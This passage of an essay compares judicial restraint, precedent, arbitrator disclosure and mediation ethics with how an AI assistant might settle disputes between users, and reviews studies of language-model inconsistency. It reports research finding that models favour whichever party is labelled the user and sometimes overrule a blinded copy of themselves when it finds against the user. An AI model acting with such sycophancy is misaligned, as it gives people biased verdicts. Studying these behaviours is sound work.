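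A court can also hold that a question belongs to politics and that no judge should answer it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), voters complained that Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, although people had moved to the cities. The Supreme Court let them sue, but it also listed the signs of a political question, including a constitutional text that gives the matter to another branch of government and a lack of workable standards for judges to apply. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court held by five votes to four that federal judges had no such standard for deciding when a party had drawn districts too heavily in its own favour. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that lower courts had already found and used such standards.

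An assistant needs these doctrines less because it is already free to decline. When it withholds its opinion on abortion, it leaves a choice to citizens, much as the political question doctrine does. *Rucho* shows the risk of taking this too far, since the federal courts' withdrawal left the electoral maps in the control of the people who had drawn them.

### How much to decide

In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the best-known list of rules for avoiding constitutional questions. Shareholders in an Alabama power company wanted to cancel its deal with a federal agency that sold electricity from a government dam. The majority held that the Constitution allowed the sale. Brandeis agreed with the result but thought the shareholders had no right to raise the question.

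Four of his seven rules concern whether to decide. They keep out staged lawsuits, premature questions, challengers whom the law has not harmed and challengers who have accepted its benefits. The other three concern how much to decide. A court should make no constitutional rule broader than the facts require, should rest its decision on some other ground if it can, and should, where possible, read a statute in a way that raises no constitutional doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* gives three reasons for this caution: constitutional rulings have broad effects, unelected judges are overriding elected legislators, and the Court depends on public goodwill to get its rulings obeyed.

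Courts also normally decide only what the parties raise. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), an immigration consultant had charged each client $6,800 to file applications for a programme whose deadline she knew they had missed. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, her lawyers argued that the law was vague and could not constitutionally apply to what she had done. The appeal judges instead invited three outside organisations to argue that the law restricted too much of other people's speech, gave them twice as much time to argue as her own side, and struck the law down on that ground.

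The Supreme Court unanimously set the ruling aside because the judges had taken over the case. It called the principle "supple, not ironclad", and noted that when courts have departed from it, they have usually done so to protect people without lawyers. In 2023 a party did raise the question about other people's speech, and the Court upheld the law.

That exception covers most of an assistant's users. A judge can leave the choice of arguments to Sineneng-Smith's lawyers because they know what to ask for, but Ines may not know which question matters. Sineneng-Smith's clients didn't either. They paid her more than $3.3 million in total for help with a form, when they needed to be told that the deadline had passed.

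Deference to legislatures works differently from these rules, though it is often listed with them. Thayer, in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893), argued that courts should strike down a law only if it very clearly violated the Constitution. He was responding to conservative lawyers who wanted judges to block economic regulation. A court that follows him still decides the constitutional question, and may decide it very broadly, but it requires much stronger grounds to strike down a law than to uphold it. Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* objects that he misread the early decisions he relied on.

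An assistant can show Thayer's kind of deference to a choice that belongs to someone else. If Rob and Ines have already agreed to split the £300 equally, an assistant that would have divided it 60–40 has no reason to reopen the matter. But it should speak up if they have plainly made a mistake, such as counting the cleaning charge twice.

### Sunstein's minimalism

Judicial minimalism means deciding a case on the narrowest and least theoretical ground that resolves it. Cass Sunstein, whose idea of agreement without shared principles Caputo applies to AI, gave the approach its fullest defence. In *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword*, Sunstein (1996) distinguishes two ways a ruling can be minimal, by being narrow or by being shallow. A narrow ruling covers little beyond the case at hand, while a wide one covers many others. A shallow ruling rests on a reason that people with different philosophies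 could accept, while a deep one commits the court to a theory of, say, what equality or privacy is for.

His main example from that year was *Romer v. Evans*. Colorado's voters had barred the state and its cities from protecting gay people against discrimination. The Supreme Court struck the measure down because it singled out one group for a broad disadvantage that no legitimate purpose explained. The Court did not decide whether a state could punish gay sex or had to allow gay marriage, and it offered no general theory of equality, so justices who disagreed about all of those things could sign the opinion.

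A judge who gives shallow reasons also shows the losing side some respect. If a judge orders Ines to pay because the check-out report blames her, Ines can keep her own view of what flatmates owe each other. A judge who ordered the same payment on a theory of personal responsibility would also reject that view.

Sunstein's test for how far to go is to keep two kinds of cost low. Decision costs are the time and effort that judges, lawyers and everyone else spend on reaching answers. Error costs depend on how many answers are wrong and how much harm each does. Suppose that a court could write a wide rule about work phones in 40 hours, after which later judges would need no time but would get 10% of cases wrong. A narrow ruling would take 10 hours. Each later judge would then spend 2 hours and get 5% wrong. If each error does as much harm as 20 wasted hours, the costs over *n* later cases are:

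wide rule = 40 + *n* × (0.10 × 20) = 40 + 2*n*

narrow ruling = 10 + *n* × (2 + 0.05 × 20) = 10 + 3*n*

The narrow ruling takes fewer total hours if there are fewer than 30 later cases, and the wide rule takes fewer if there are more, even though it produces twice as many errors. If each error adds 60 hours instead, the totals become 40 + 6*n* for the wide rule and 10 + 5*n* for the narrow ruling, which then always takes fewer. These figures are invented, and real judges could only guess at them, but they show why the test gives no general answer. Sunstein (2006) agrees in *Problems with Minimalism* that a general preference for narrow rulings is no easier to defend than a general preference for rules.

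### What narrow rulings leave behind

Critics of minimalism mostly object to its effects on the people who have to work with the ruling afterwards. Siegel (2005), in *A theory in search of a court, and itself*, argues that minimalism at the Supreme Court multiplies both kinds of cost, because lower courts look to the Court for guidance. Law & Liberty's *Against Judicial Minimalism* argues that minimalism taken to its limit would mean naming the winner and giving no reasons. It adds that a judge who ties each ruling to the particular facts of the case keeps more discretion for the next one, so minimalism can increase judges' power even though it looks modest.

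*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) gave these critics a good example. Jeff Quon, a California police sergeant, had a pager from his department, which had warned officers that it could audit their messages. A lieutenant then told him he could avoid an audit by paying for any use over the monthly limit. When the lieutenant tired of collecting the money, the police chief obtained transcripts to see whether the limit was too low. Of 456 messages during Quon's working hours in one month, at most 57 concerned work, and some of the rest were sexually explicit. Quon sued for breach of privacy.

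The Supreme Court ruled against him without deciding whether he had a right to privacy in the messages. It assumed he did and held that the search was reasonable anyway, because it had a proper work purpose and was not excessive. Justice Anthony Kennedy feared that a broad ruling on a changing technology would have effects nobody could predict. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but called this reasoning "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Leading Cases* (2010) pointed out that pagers were hardly new by then. It also criticized the Court for leaving lower courts with a 1987 test flexible enough to support whatever conclusion a judge wanted.

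A month after *Quon*, a federal appeals court withdrew its broad ruling that Charles Rehberg had no right to privacy in his emails. Rehberg had exposed mismanagement at a public hospital in Georgia, and a prosecutor had used a sham subpoena to get the emails. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Ever Happened to Rehberg v. Paulk?* (2010), which welcomed the change, the judges now doubted that it was prudent to set a broad precedent on so limited a record. They ruled only that the prosecutors had immunity. EFF, a digital rights group, called the new decision unfortunate because Rehberg still lost, on the ground that his right was not "clearly established". The new decision left everyone else with an email account better off than the first ruling had, but a right can hardly become clearly established if courts keep declining to say whether it exists.

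Judges also practise restraint selectively. The New York Review of Books quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's maxim that if a court need not decide more, "it is necessary not to decide more". In the 2012 case on President Obama's health-care law, Roberts upheld the requirement to buy insurance as a tax, but also wrote that Congress could not have imposed it under its power over commerce. Levinson doubts that Roberts needed to address the commerce power, and adds that the Court could have treated the challenge as premature, since nobody would owe the tax until 2014. Roberts explained that the law read more naturally as a command than as a tax, so he had to reject the commerce argument before he had reason to read it as a tax.

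Judges are more to blame than the doctrine when they apply it selectively, but the doctrine offers so many ways out that selective use is hard to prove. It would be easier to detect in an AI assistant. Researchers could extend Finke and Casper's test by counting how often an assistant answers only the narrow question when it concerns its own developer but draws general lessons when it concerns a rival.

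### One question at four settings

Suppose Ines later works for a Connecticut city government that gives her a phone. Under a written policy, the city may read messages sent on the phone. The bill is high, and her manager wants to look at her texts from March to see whether the city needs a larger plan. Ines asks her assistant whether her employer may read her messages.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
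| Narrow | The city can probably read her March texts, because its policy warned her and it is only checking the bill. | The city can probably read her March texts, because privacy at work depends on consent and she accepted the policy. |
| Wide | Public employers in her state can generally read messages on phones they own if they have given written notice and have a work reason. | Because privacy at work depends on consent, an employer may read anything its staff have agreed to let it read, on any device and for any purpose. |

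The narrow, shallow answer rests on two facts that Ines can check. She and her manager could both accept it, even if she finds monitoring degrading and he thinks of the phone as city property, like a desk. It also makes few claims, so there are fewer chances to be wrong. If an assistant is right about each claim 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer with two claims is entirely correct about 90% of the time and one with ten claims about 60%.

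A theory of privacy would add little here. Ines did not ask for one, and the consent theory, stated broadly, would let a policy open her private email to the city. That result is doubtful; the Court in *Quon* thought that searching a personal account would be far more intrusive than auditing a work pager. Ines might want the theory if she sat on a committee rewriting the policy.

The wide, shallow answer is better if she is deciding how to use the phone for the next two years. In Sunstein's terms, she has many later cases to decide and would rather not consult an assistant about each. But the rule depends on the state she works in. Connecticut requires employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, with some exceptions, and many other states do not. An assistant that gave every user the same wide rule would mislead many of them.

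A narrow answer can also mislead. Suppose Ines's private email is open on the same phone, and she plans to delete the March texts before handing it over. "Yes, the city can probably read them" is accurate, but it omits that her private account is a separate question and that deleting messages after her manager has asked for them could get her fired. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether the city could search the account. It should keep its answer narrow but mention any fact likely to change what she does next, asking first if it can't tell which facts those are.

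A court can leave such questions open with less risk than an assistant can, because somebody usually brings them back. Five months after the Georgia ruling, another federal appeals court held that the government generally needs a warrant to read the contents of people's emails. Lawyers had read the earlier opinions and knew what was still open. Ines may close the app after the first "yes" and never ask again, and no other user will learn from her answer. The assistant should therefore tell her, in a sentence, that it has considered only the texts on the city's phone. If her manager then asks for her email password, she will know that she needs a new answer.

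## Treating like cases alike across users

If a stranger asks the assistant about a burnt worktop and gets a kinder answer than Ines did, Ines will not find out. In court, she could cite an earlier case like hers and ask why she should be treated worse.

### Which differences matter

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle traced quarrels to equal people getting unequal shares and unequal people getting equal ones. *Constitutional Law and Equality* calls his ideal proportional equality. In the *Politics*, for example, he argued that the best flutes should go to the best players, not the highest-born, because noble birth does not help anyone play.

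The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), made treating like cases alike a central part of justice, but called it "an empty form" until someone settles which resemblances and differences matter. For a judge, the law usually settles this. She applies a murder statute justly if she convicts everyone who did what it forbids, whatever their religion. Hart added that a judge could apply a wicked law just as evenly.

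Courts treat like cases alike by following precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a court follows a precedent because the earlier case is the same as the new one, and argues by analogy when the earlier case is only similar. In England and the United States, a lower court must follow a higher court's ruling even if it disagrees, unless it can "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference.

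In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to send his wife £30 a month while he worked abroad, because couples do not normally mean such promises to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), a husband who had left his wife signed a note promising her the house once she had paid off the mortgage. The same court enforced his promise. It distinguished *Balfour*, and showed later couples which difference mattered, by explaining that the Merritts had already separated and that separated couples bargain much as strangers do.

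In 1982 the American law professor Peter Westen argued that the principle has no content of its own. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge needs a rule about which features count before she can call them alike. She can then decide each case by applying that rule, without comparing the two. If tenants must pay for burns they cause, Ines owes money because she caused a burn, whatever happened to anyone else. Westen concluded that lawyers should stop talking about equality because it only confuses them. Cohen restates Westen's objection for American constitutional law in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, arguing that equality alone cannot show which people are in a similar position.

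Westen's critics reply that he showed only that the principle is insufficient, not that it is useless. It still requires anyone who treats two people differently to name a difference between them and defend it. This reply is most convincing when a rule allows a range of outcomes. Suppose a court may lawfully award anything from £8,000 to £14,000 for a broken wrist. Two people with the same injury could get awards at opposite ends of that range without either judge breaking a rule, and nobody would notice the unfairness without comparing the awards.

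### Noise and bias

Statisticians would call the gap between those two awards noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgments of the same or equivalent cases. Bias is an average error in one direction. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the distinction widely known in their 2021 book *Noise*. The two combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right award for the wrist is £10,000, and four judges would award £8,000, £10,000, £12,000 and £14,000. In thousands of pounds, their errors are −2, 0, +2 and +4. The average error, or bias, is +1. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they spread around that average. Here it is √5, or about 2.2.

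panel of four: (4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6 = 1² + (√5)²

judge who always awards £13,000: 3² + 0² = 9

The second judge treats every claimant exactly alike but still does worse than the panel. A judge who always awarded £12,000 would do better than the panel, with a score of 4. Consistency therefore helps only if the bias that comes with it is small enough, in this example below about £2,450.

Researchers can measure noise by comparing several judgments of the same case, but to measure bias they also need to know the right award. They can therefore test a model's consistency far more easily than its correctness, and a model that makes the same mistake every time can still do well on a consistency test.

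### The same question asked again

Virginia's Supreme Court once removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares leading models to him. The researchers took 500 U.S. appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. A model summarised each case in five paragraphs, with new names and the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, putting each case to each model 20 times at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make output least random.

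Claude 3.5 changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. People might also vary in how they weigh the arguments in cases that divided a panel of judges, but a judge normally decides a case once and can look up her earlier decision.

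Those models are now out of date, and newer tests have used other questions. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises a study that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four models. On complex tasks, the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same conclusion with the same reasoning only 57% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, all four were at least 97% consistent.

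In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 eight versions of a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident, 25 times each, and it chose the legally correct state all 200 times. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, 61 federal judges did so only 52% of the time, though some may have been trying to spare a badly injured passenger a cap on her damages. Each version was designed to have a correct answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which judges had disagreed. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore little evidence of how consistent it would be on a close case.

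Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral questions to five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model's verdict varied across repeats on at most seven questions, whether or not it reasoned first. But Madur asked each question only three times. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, three tries will include a different answer about 14% of the time, and 20 tries about 64%.

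An assistant can reduce noise by answering several times in the background and giving the majority answer. Suppose a model finds for Rob in 70% of its answers to a dispute. Two people who each ask once will get the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the assistant takes the majority of five answers, the figure rises to about 73%. This method takes five times as much computation and leaves any bias in place. It also hides from both people that the case was close, and the assistant would help them more by telling them.

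### The same question in other words

Users rarely type identical questions, so sensitivity to wording probably matters more in practice. It has begun to matter in courts too. Kevin Newsom, a U.S. appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are consistent enough for this use by giving 15 models 138 insurance disputes in nine wordings, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and a version with the options in reverse order.

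Fifteen models each judged 138 disputes under nine wordings, and a model gave the same verdict under all nine in only nine of the 2,070 cases. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did so on five disputes. Some of the wordings would confuse people as well, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, models gave the same verdict under the other five only 33% of the time. Three models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in all 138 disputes, which was perfectly consistent but apparently took no account of the facts.

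Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. A court would refuse to rehear a claim it had already decided, but Rob can ask his assistant as often as he likes and show Ines only the reply he prefers.

Most of the models in that study were small, and even GPT-4 is old. Each of Madur's five newer models gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, but the improvement looks large.

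A model could pass every test of this kind by never changing its answer. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs changes that should not affect a verdict, such as a paraphrase or a defendant's wealth, with changes that should, such as whether the defendant acted on purpose. They report that existing models make both kinds of mistake, reacting to irrelevant details and confusing similar offences. Their method also supports Westen's point, since someone had to decide which changes were relevant before the test.

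### The same dispute with the labels swapped

The biggest risk for the flatmates is an answer that depends on who is asking. Researchers can check for this with a party-swap test, which gives a model the same dispute twice with the parties' labels swapped. The same person should win both times. If whoever is labelled the user wins instead, the model is deciding by the label rather than the facts.

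*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and washing-up. The model always saw both people's accounts in full, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side", and had to answer "You" or "Them". Christian and Mazor swapped the labels and also the order, so nothing else could explain a change in the verdict. This is a cleaner test than comparing verdicts on two separately told stories.

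Christian and Mazor measured each model's preference in log-odds, a scale on which each extra point multiplies the odds of choosing a side by about 2.7. When a side was marked as the user's, GPT-4.1's support for it rose by 9.34 points on average, and Qwen's by 16.10. Even the smaller shift would turn odds of 100 to 1 against a side into odds of more than 100 to 1 in its favour. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, so its average understates its bias in individual disputes. As Christian and Mazor point out, a bias against one user doesn't make up for a bias in favour of another.

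They then tried telling the models to be fair. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 points under every instruction. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it did not know. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and leaned against the user by 5.94 points.

The same thing happened with race and gender. Christian and Mazor gave the models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details partly reduced the average differences between groups, but it moved individual answers further from those the models gave without the details. For GPT-4.1, the gap was 3.85 points with no instruction, 4.64 when it was told to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when it was told to answer as if it did not know them. People are also bad at working out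 what they would have thought without a piece of information.

A judge who hears something she should not have heard can only try to disregard it, but a model can consult a fresh copy of itself that never received the information. In the disputes, the copy saw only "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and the original model read the copy's verdict before answering. This reduced the bias towards the user far more than any instruction did. For race and gender, it left no significant difference between groups.

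Some bias towards the user remained in the disputes because the models overruled the copy more often when it had found against the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor interpret this as partly intentional sycophancy. That may be too strong, since a bias the model cannot detect could have the same effect when it decides whether to accept the verdict. A developer could avoid the problem by giving users the copy's verdict directly. The developer would have to build this procedure in, because the models rarely consulted a copy about a dispute on their own, and often left out necessary facts when they did.

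These results come from two older models that had to choose a side in one word and could not divide the blame. Newer models may do better, but not necessarily. In *Judge AI*, half of the newer models that could read the full case file favoured a sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o had not. Blinding also cannot make up for one person's missing account, so it works best when both people have given theirs.

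### When answers should differ

An assistant can still properly give different answers to different people. It should tell Ines about the deposit rules where she lives, explain them more simply to a teenager than to a solicitor, and be gentle with someone who is upset. If Rob and Ines each ask for help with a firm letter, the two letters will contradict each other, but the assistant will have treated them alike by helping each to argue their case.

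*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests that personalisation may change an answer's conversational nuance but not its core information. In a dispute, the core is the verdict and the reasons for it. A model could tell Rob kindly, and Ines briefly, that Ines owes £100. This distinction is harder to draw when a model chooses what to emphasise. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a news summary that adopts the reader's politics without openly agreeing with the reader, and accepts that people will disagree about when this goes too far.

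One way to draw the line is to ask whether the assistant could explain the difference to both people. Ines could accept that Rob got another answer because he lives under another country's law, but not because he was the one typing or because the assistant remembered that he dislikes being told he is wrong. The risk from memory is growing as assistants store more about their users. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) finds that knowing more about a user makes models more emotionally supportive, while the effect on their independence depends on their role.

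### Whether a model should follow precedent

Copies of a model share the same training, which makes their decisions somewhat consistent without a rule of precedent. But a model normally has no record of how it decided other users' disputes, and an update can change its answers overnight, without the explicit statement a court makes when it overrules an earlier case.

A developer could give a model something like precedent by publishing a collection of decided disputes, with personal details removed, and training the model to follow the closest one or explain why the new case is different. Users could then predict what the assistant would say, and Ines could object that her case is more like example 12 than example 9. OpenAI's worked examples of good and bad answers already work a little like this, but the company writes them in advance instead of drawing them from real disputes.

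Ordinary chats would make poor precedents, however. A court's precedents come from cases in which both sides had a chance to argue, and a higher court can correct them. Rob's chat contains only one side of a private quarrel, and if it set a precedent, a mistake in the model's answer would be repeated in every similar quarrel. Precedent suits an organisation that uses a model to decide thousands of refund or insurance claims, with evidence from both sides on file. The organisation would also need a way to overrule a bad decision and reopen the claims that relied on it.

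### One error for everyone

A model that answered everyone consistently would have no noise, so all its error would be bias. Suppose 10,000 tenants each owe their landlord £100 for a damaged worktop. If they all ask one assistant that always answers £120, they overpay by £200,000 in total. If they ask various friends and advisers, half of whom say £60 and half £140, the overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel, but every tenant pays £40 too much or too little.

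The assistant has the lower mean squared error here, 400 against 1,600. That is the right comparison for a single tenant who dislikes large mistakes, but it does not reflect the fact that all of the assistant's errors benefit landlords. A small bias against every tenant can shift more money from one group to the other than large errors that favour tenants in some cases and landlords in others.

Replacing many human judges with one model can also eliminate a reasonable minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same answers to a Thai bar exam. On the contested items, two examiners read the marking rules one way and the third read them differently, and both readings were internally consistent. Twenty-two of the models graded at or near the majority's reading, and only one approached the minority's.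 *The Judge Variable* (2025) criticises research on predicting judgments for treating this kind of uniformity as the correct application of the law.

Competition between developers preserves some variety in models' judgments. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked different models whether to break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than performing it. One model recommended breaking it 3.9% of the time, and another effectively always. But on the legal disputes Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, any two models gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, though the models agreed with the real courts only about half the time. Similar training may explain why the models agreed with each other, or some of the case summaries may have favored one side. Someone who consults a second model may therefore get a less independent opinion than they think.

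Disagreement also helps reveal errors. The U.S. Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts have reached different answers to the same question, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. When a single model gives everyone the same wrong answer, there is no such disagreement, so somebody has to compare its answers with another source to find the error. The developer of Rob's assistant could pay experienced deposit adjudicators to decide a random sample of worktop disputes without seeing the model's verdicts. If the model's figures were on average £20 higher than the adjudicators', the developer would have good reason to suspect that the model was biased, although the adjudicators might be wrong instead.

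## Arbitrators and mediators as a middle model

A court assigns a judge to a dispute, but the parties can instead choose an arbitrator, whose decision will bind them, or a mediator, who can only help them reach their own agreement. Both professions have had to work out what impartiality requires of someone whom the parties select and pay. Their rules fit an AI assistant better than judges' rules in some ways, because people choose their assistants too.

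### How choice and payment change the job

Lord Hodge compared arbitrators with judges in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), a UK Supreme Court case about an arbitrator's undisclosed appointments. A judge has a public salary and a secure post, usually sits in open court, and makes decisions that can usually be appealed. An arbitrator works in private for fees the parties pay, and courts have very little power to review her decisions. If she makes her living from arbitration, she also has a financial interest in getting further appointments. This may make her reluctant to annoy the lawyers, for example by managing the case more firmly than they would like.

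On a panel of three, each side usually names one arbitrator, and those two try to agree on a chair. English law expects all three to be equally impartial, but some lawyers hope their nominee will favour their client. The UK Supreme Court quoted Martin Hunter, an experienced arbitration lawyer, who wrote in 1986 that he looked for an arbitrator with "the maximum predisposition towards my client" and the least appearance of bias.

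When both sides expect to come back, an arbitrator who wants more work has to satisfy both. But when a company has a case every month and the employee will never arbitrate again, the arbitrator has more reason to satisfy the company. Alexander Colvin, an American scholar of labour relations, reported in 2011 on employment cases run by the American Arbitration Association (AAA). Employees won about 12% of the cases in which the employer and the arbitrator had met more than once, and about 23% of the others. Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, since large employers can settle their weak cases and fight only the strong ones.

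The company that sells an AI model wants repeat business, even though the model itself has no stake in it. If a letting agency paid for an AI system to decide all its deposit disputes, the seller would have the same reason as Colvin's arbitrators to keep the agency happy.

### Disclosure and the right to object

Arbitrators rely on disclosure much more than judges do. The International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024) are not law, but arbitrators and many courts treat them as the standard. The Guidelines set a stricter test for disqualification than for disclosure.

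An arbitrator must disclose anything that might raise doubts about her "in the eyes of the parties", including when she is unsure whether it would. She must step down only if she doubts her own impartiality, or if a reasonable observer would think it likely that something other than the merits might influence her, so she will disclose many things that do not disqualify her. The duty to disclose lasts until the final award, and a waiver signed in advance does not end it. If professional secrecy prevents her from making a required disclosure, she must decline the appointment.

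A party who learns of a connection must object within 30 days or lose the right to. If a party objects and the arbitrator wants to stay, the institution running the case or a court decides whether to remove her. The guidelines sort common situations into coloured lists to make the outcomes more predictable. The last column below adds the nearest equivalent for an assistant that two people have asked to decide a dispute.

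| List | Example for an arbitrator | What follows | Nearest case for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, cannot be waived | She is a director of one of the parties | She may not sit, even if both sides agree | Its developer is one of the parties |
| Red, can be waived | She has advised one side on the dispute | She may sit only if both sides know and expressly agree | It has already advised Rob about the quarrel |
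| Orange | One side has appointed her at least twice in the past three years | She must disclose it, and may sit if nobody objects in time | One side brings it many disputes |
| Green | She has published a view on a legal question in the case, but not on the case | She need not disclose it | Its developer has published a general rule on wear and tear |

Under the guidelines, an arbitrator in principle shares her employer's identity. By that standard, if Ines claimed her £25 bank charge from the company that makes both the payment app and the assistant, the assistant could not decide the claim, even with her consent. It could decide the quarrel over the worktop, but only if Ines agreed to this knowing that Rob had consulted it first.

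### When the arbitrator says nothing

In *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968), a painting subcontractor in Puerto Rico went to arbitration over money it said it was owed. The supposedly neutral third arbitrator was an engineer who had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over four or five years, partly for work on the same projects. Nobody told the subcontractor until it had lost. The U.S. Supreme Court set the award aside 6–3, although the subcontractor did not accuse the engineer of actual bias.

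Justice Hugo Black thought courts should be "even more scrupulous" about arbitrators than about judges, because arbitrators make the final decision on both law and facts. Justice Byron White, who joined him, wrote separately that the decision did not hold arbitrators to judges' standards. He reasoned that arbitrators are useful because they work in the trades they rule on, so they will have business ties. The parties can decide which ties matter if arbitrators disclose them at the start. Justice Abe Fortas noted in dissent that the award was unanimous and that the subcontractor's lawyer, a friend of the engineer, had said he probably wouldn't have objected.

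Fortas had the stronger argument on these facts, since disclosure would probably have changed nothing. White's rule still seems right for future cases, because telling the parties about a tie at the start takes very little effort, while the loser can use one that surfaces afterwards as a pretext for starting again. Lower courts have not fully followed Black, though. Davidson (2012) noted that everywhere except in one federal circuit, a challenger had to show more than an appearance of bias. SCOTUSblog lists a later petition for the Supreme Court to choose between the two standards.

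*Halliburton* concerned repeat appointments. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, Halliburton, which had done cementing work on the well, paid about $1.1 billion to settle claims. Its insurer, Chubb, refused to cover the settlement, and the dispute went to arbitration in London. The two sides' arbitrators could not agree on a chair, so the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, one of Chubb's candidates, over Halliburton's objection that insurers kept appointing the same people.

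Six months later, Chubb appointed Rokison in another arbitration over the same disaster, this one against Transocean, the rig's owner. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case but did not tell Halliburton about the new one. Chubb could therefore have tried out its arguments on him in a case that Halliburton knew nothing about. When Halliburton found out, he apologised and offered to resign if the two sides could agree on a replacement, but Chubb wanted him to stay. The panel then ruled for Chubb. William Park, the arbitrator Halliburton had chosen, recorded his "profound disquiet about the arbitration's fairness", though he had accepted appointments from Halliburton in three related cases.

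The UK Supreme Court held that English law requires arbitrators to make such disclosures and that Rokison had broken this duty. It still refused to remove him, because a reasonable observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias. The law had been unclear, he had answered the complaint openly, and a preliminary point was likely to end, and did end, the Transocean cases before they overlapped with Halliburton's.

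The court accepted Halliburton's argument about the law but did not remove the arbitrator. A duty of disclosure is weak if an arbitrator can break it and stay on the case, although one who stays silent now can no longer say that the law was unclear. The court also allowed for custom. In grain and shipping arbitration, a small pool of specialists hears many cases about the same cargo or collision, and everyone involved expects it. Custom excuses silence only when both sides know the trade, so it would not excuse a letting agency's usual arbitrator from telling a tenant about that relationship.

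### What a mediator owes the parties

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), adopted by the American Arbitration Association and two other American professional bodies, begin with self-determination. Each party should make a free and informed choice about whether to take part, how the process works, and whether to settle. The mediator must be free of favouritism and must disclose conflicts of interest. She can usually continue after disclosing a conflict if everyone agrees, but if it would undermine the integrity of the process, she must withdraw even if the parties want her to stay. One party may pay more of her fee than the other, but she should not accept a fee that depends on the result.

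The mediator does not impose an outcome, so her impartiality mostly concerns how she conducts the mediation. If Ines knowingly accepts a poor deal, the mediator has not failed, though mediators have argued for decades about how far that principle extends.

Suppose the mediator used to decide deposit disputes and thinks Rob's claim is weak. An evaluative mediator would tell him so, because he can't make an informed choice if he badly misjudges his chances in court. Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love objected in 1996 that "evaluative mediation" is a contradiction in terms. Once a mediator gives her opinion, the parties start trying to persuade her instead of each other, and whoever she disagrees with stops trusting her.

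People also give more weight to a neutral person's opinion. If Ines's lawyer tells Rob he will lose, Rob can discount it as a bargaining tactic. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* makes this point in discussing a 2025 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association. That opinion forbids lawyer-mediators from deceiving the parties, even about each other's bottom lines, according to Indisputably's *ABA Issues Formal Opinion*. An assistant that carried offers between flatmates should not deceive them either.

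The Model Standards do not fully settle whether mediators should evaluate the parties' cases. A mediator may provide information she is qualified to give, and may suggest that the parties get a neutral evaluation. Before taking on another role in the same dispute, she must explain what would change and get their consent. On a sensible reading, she could tell both flatmates that the landlord has to justify his deductions, but would need to ask them both before predicting who would win.

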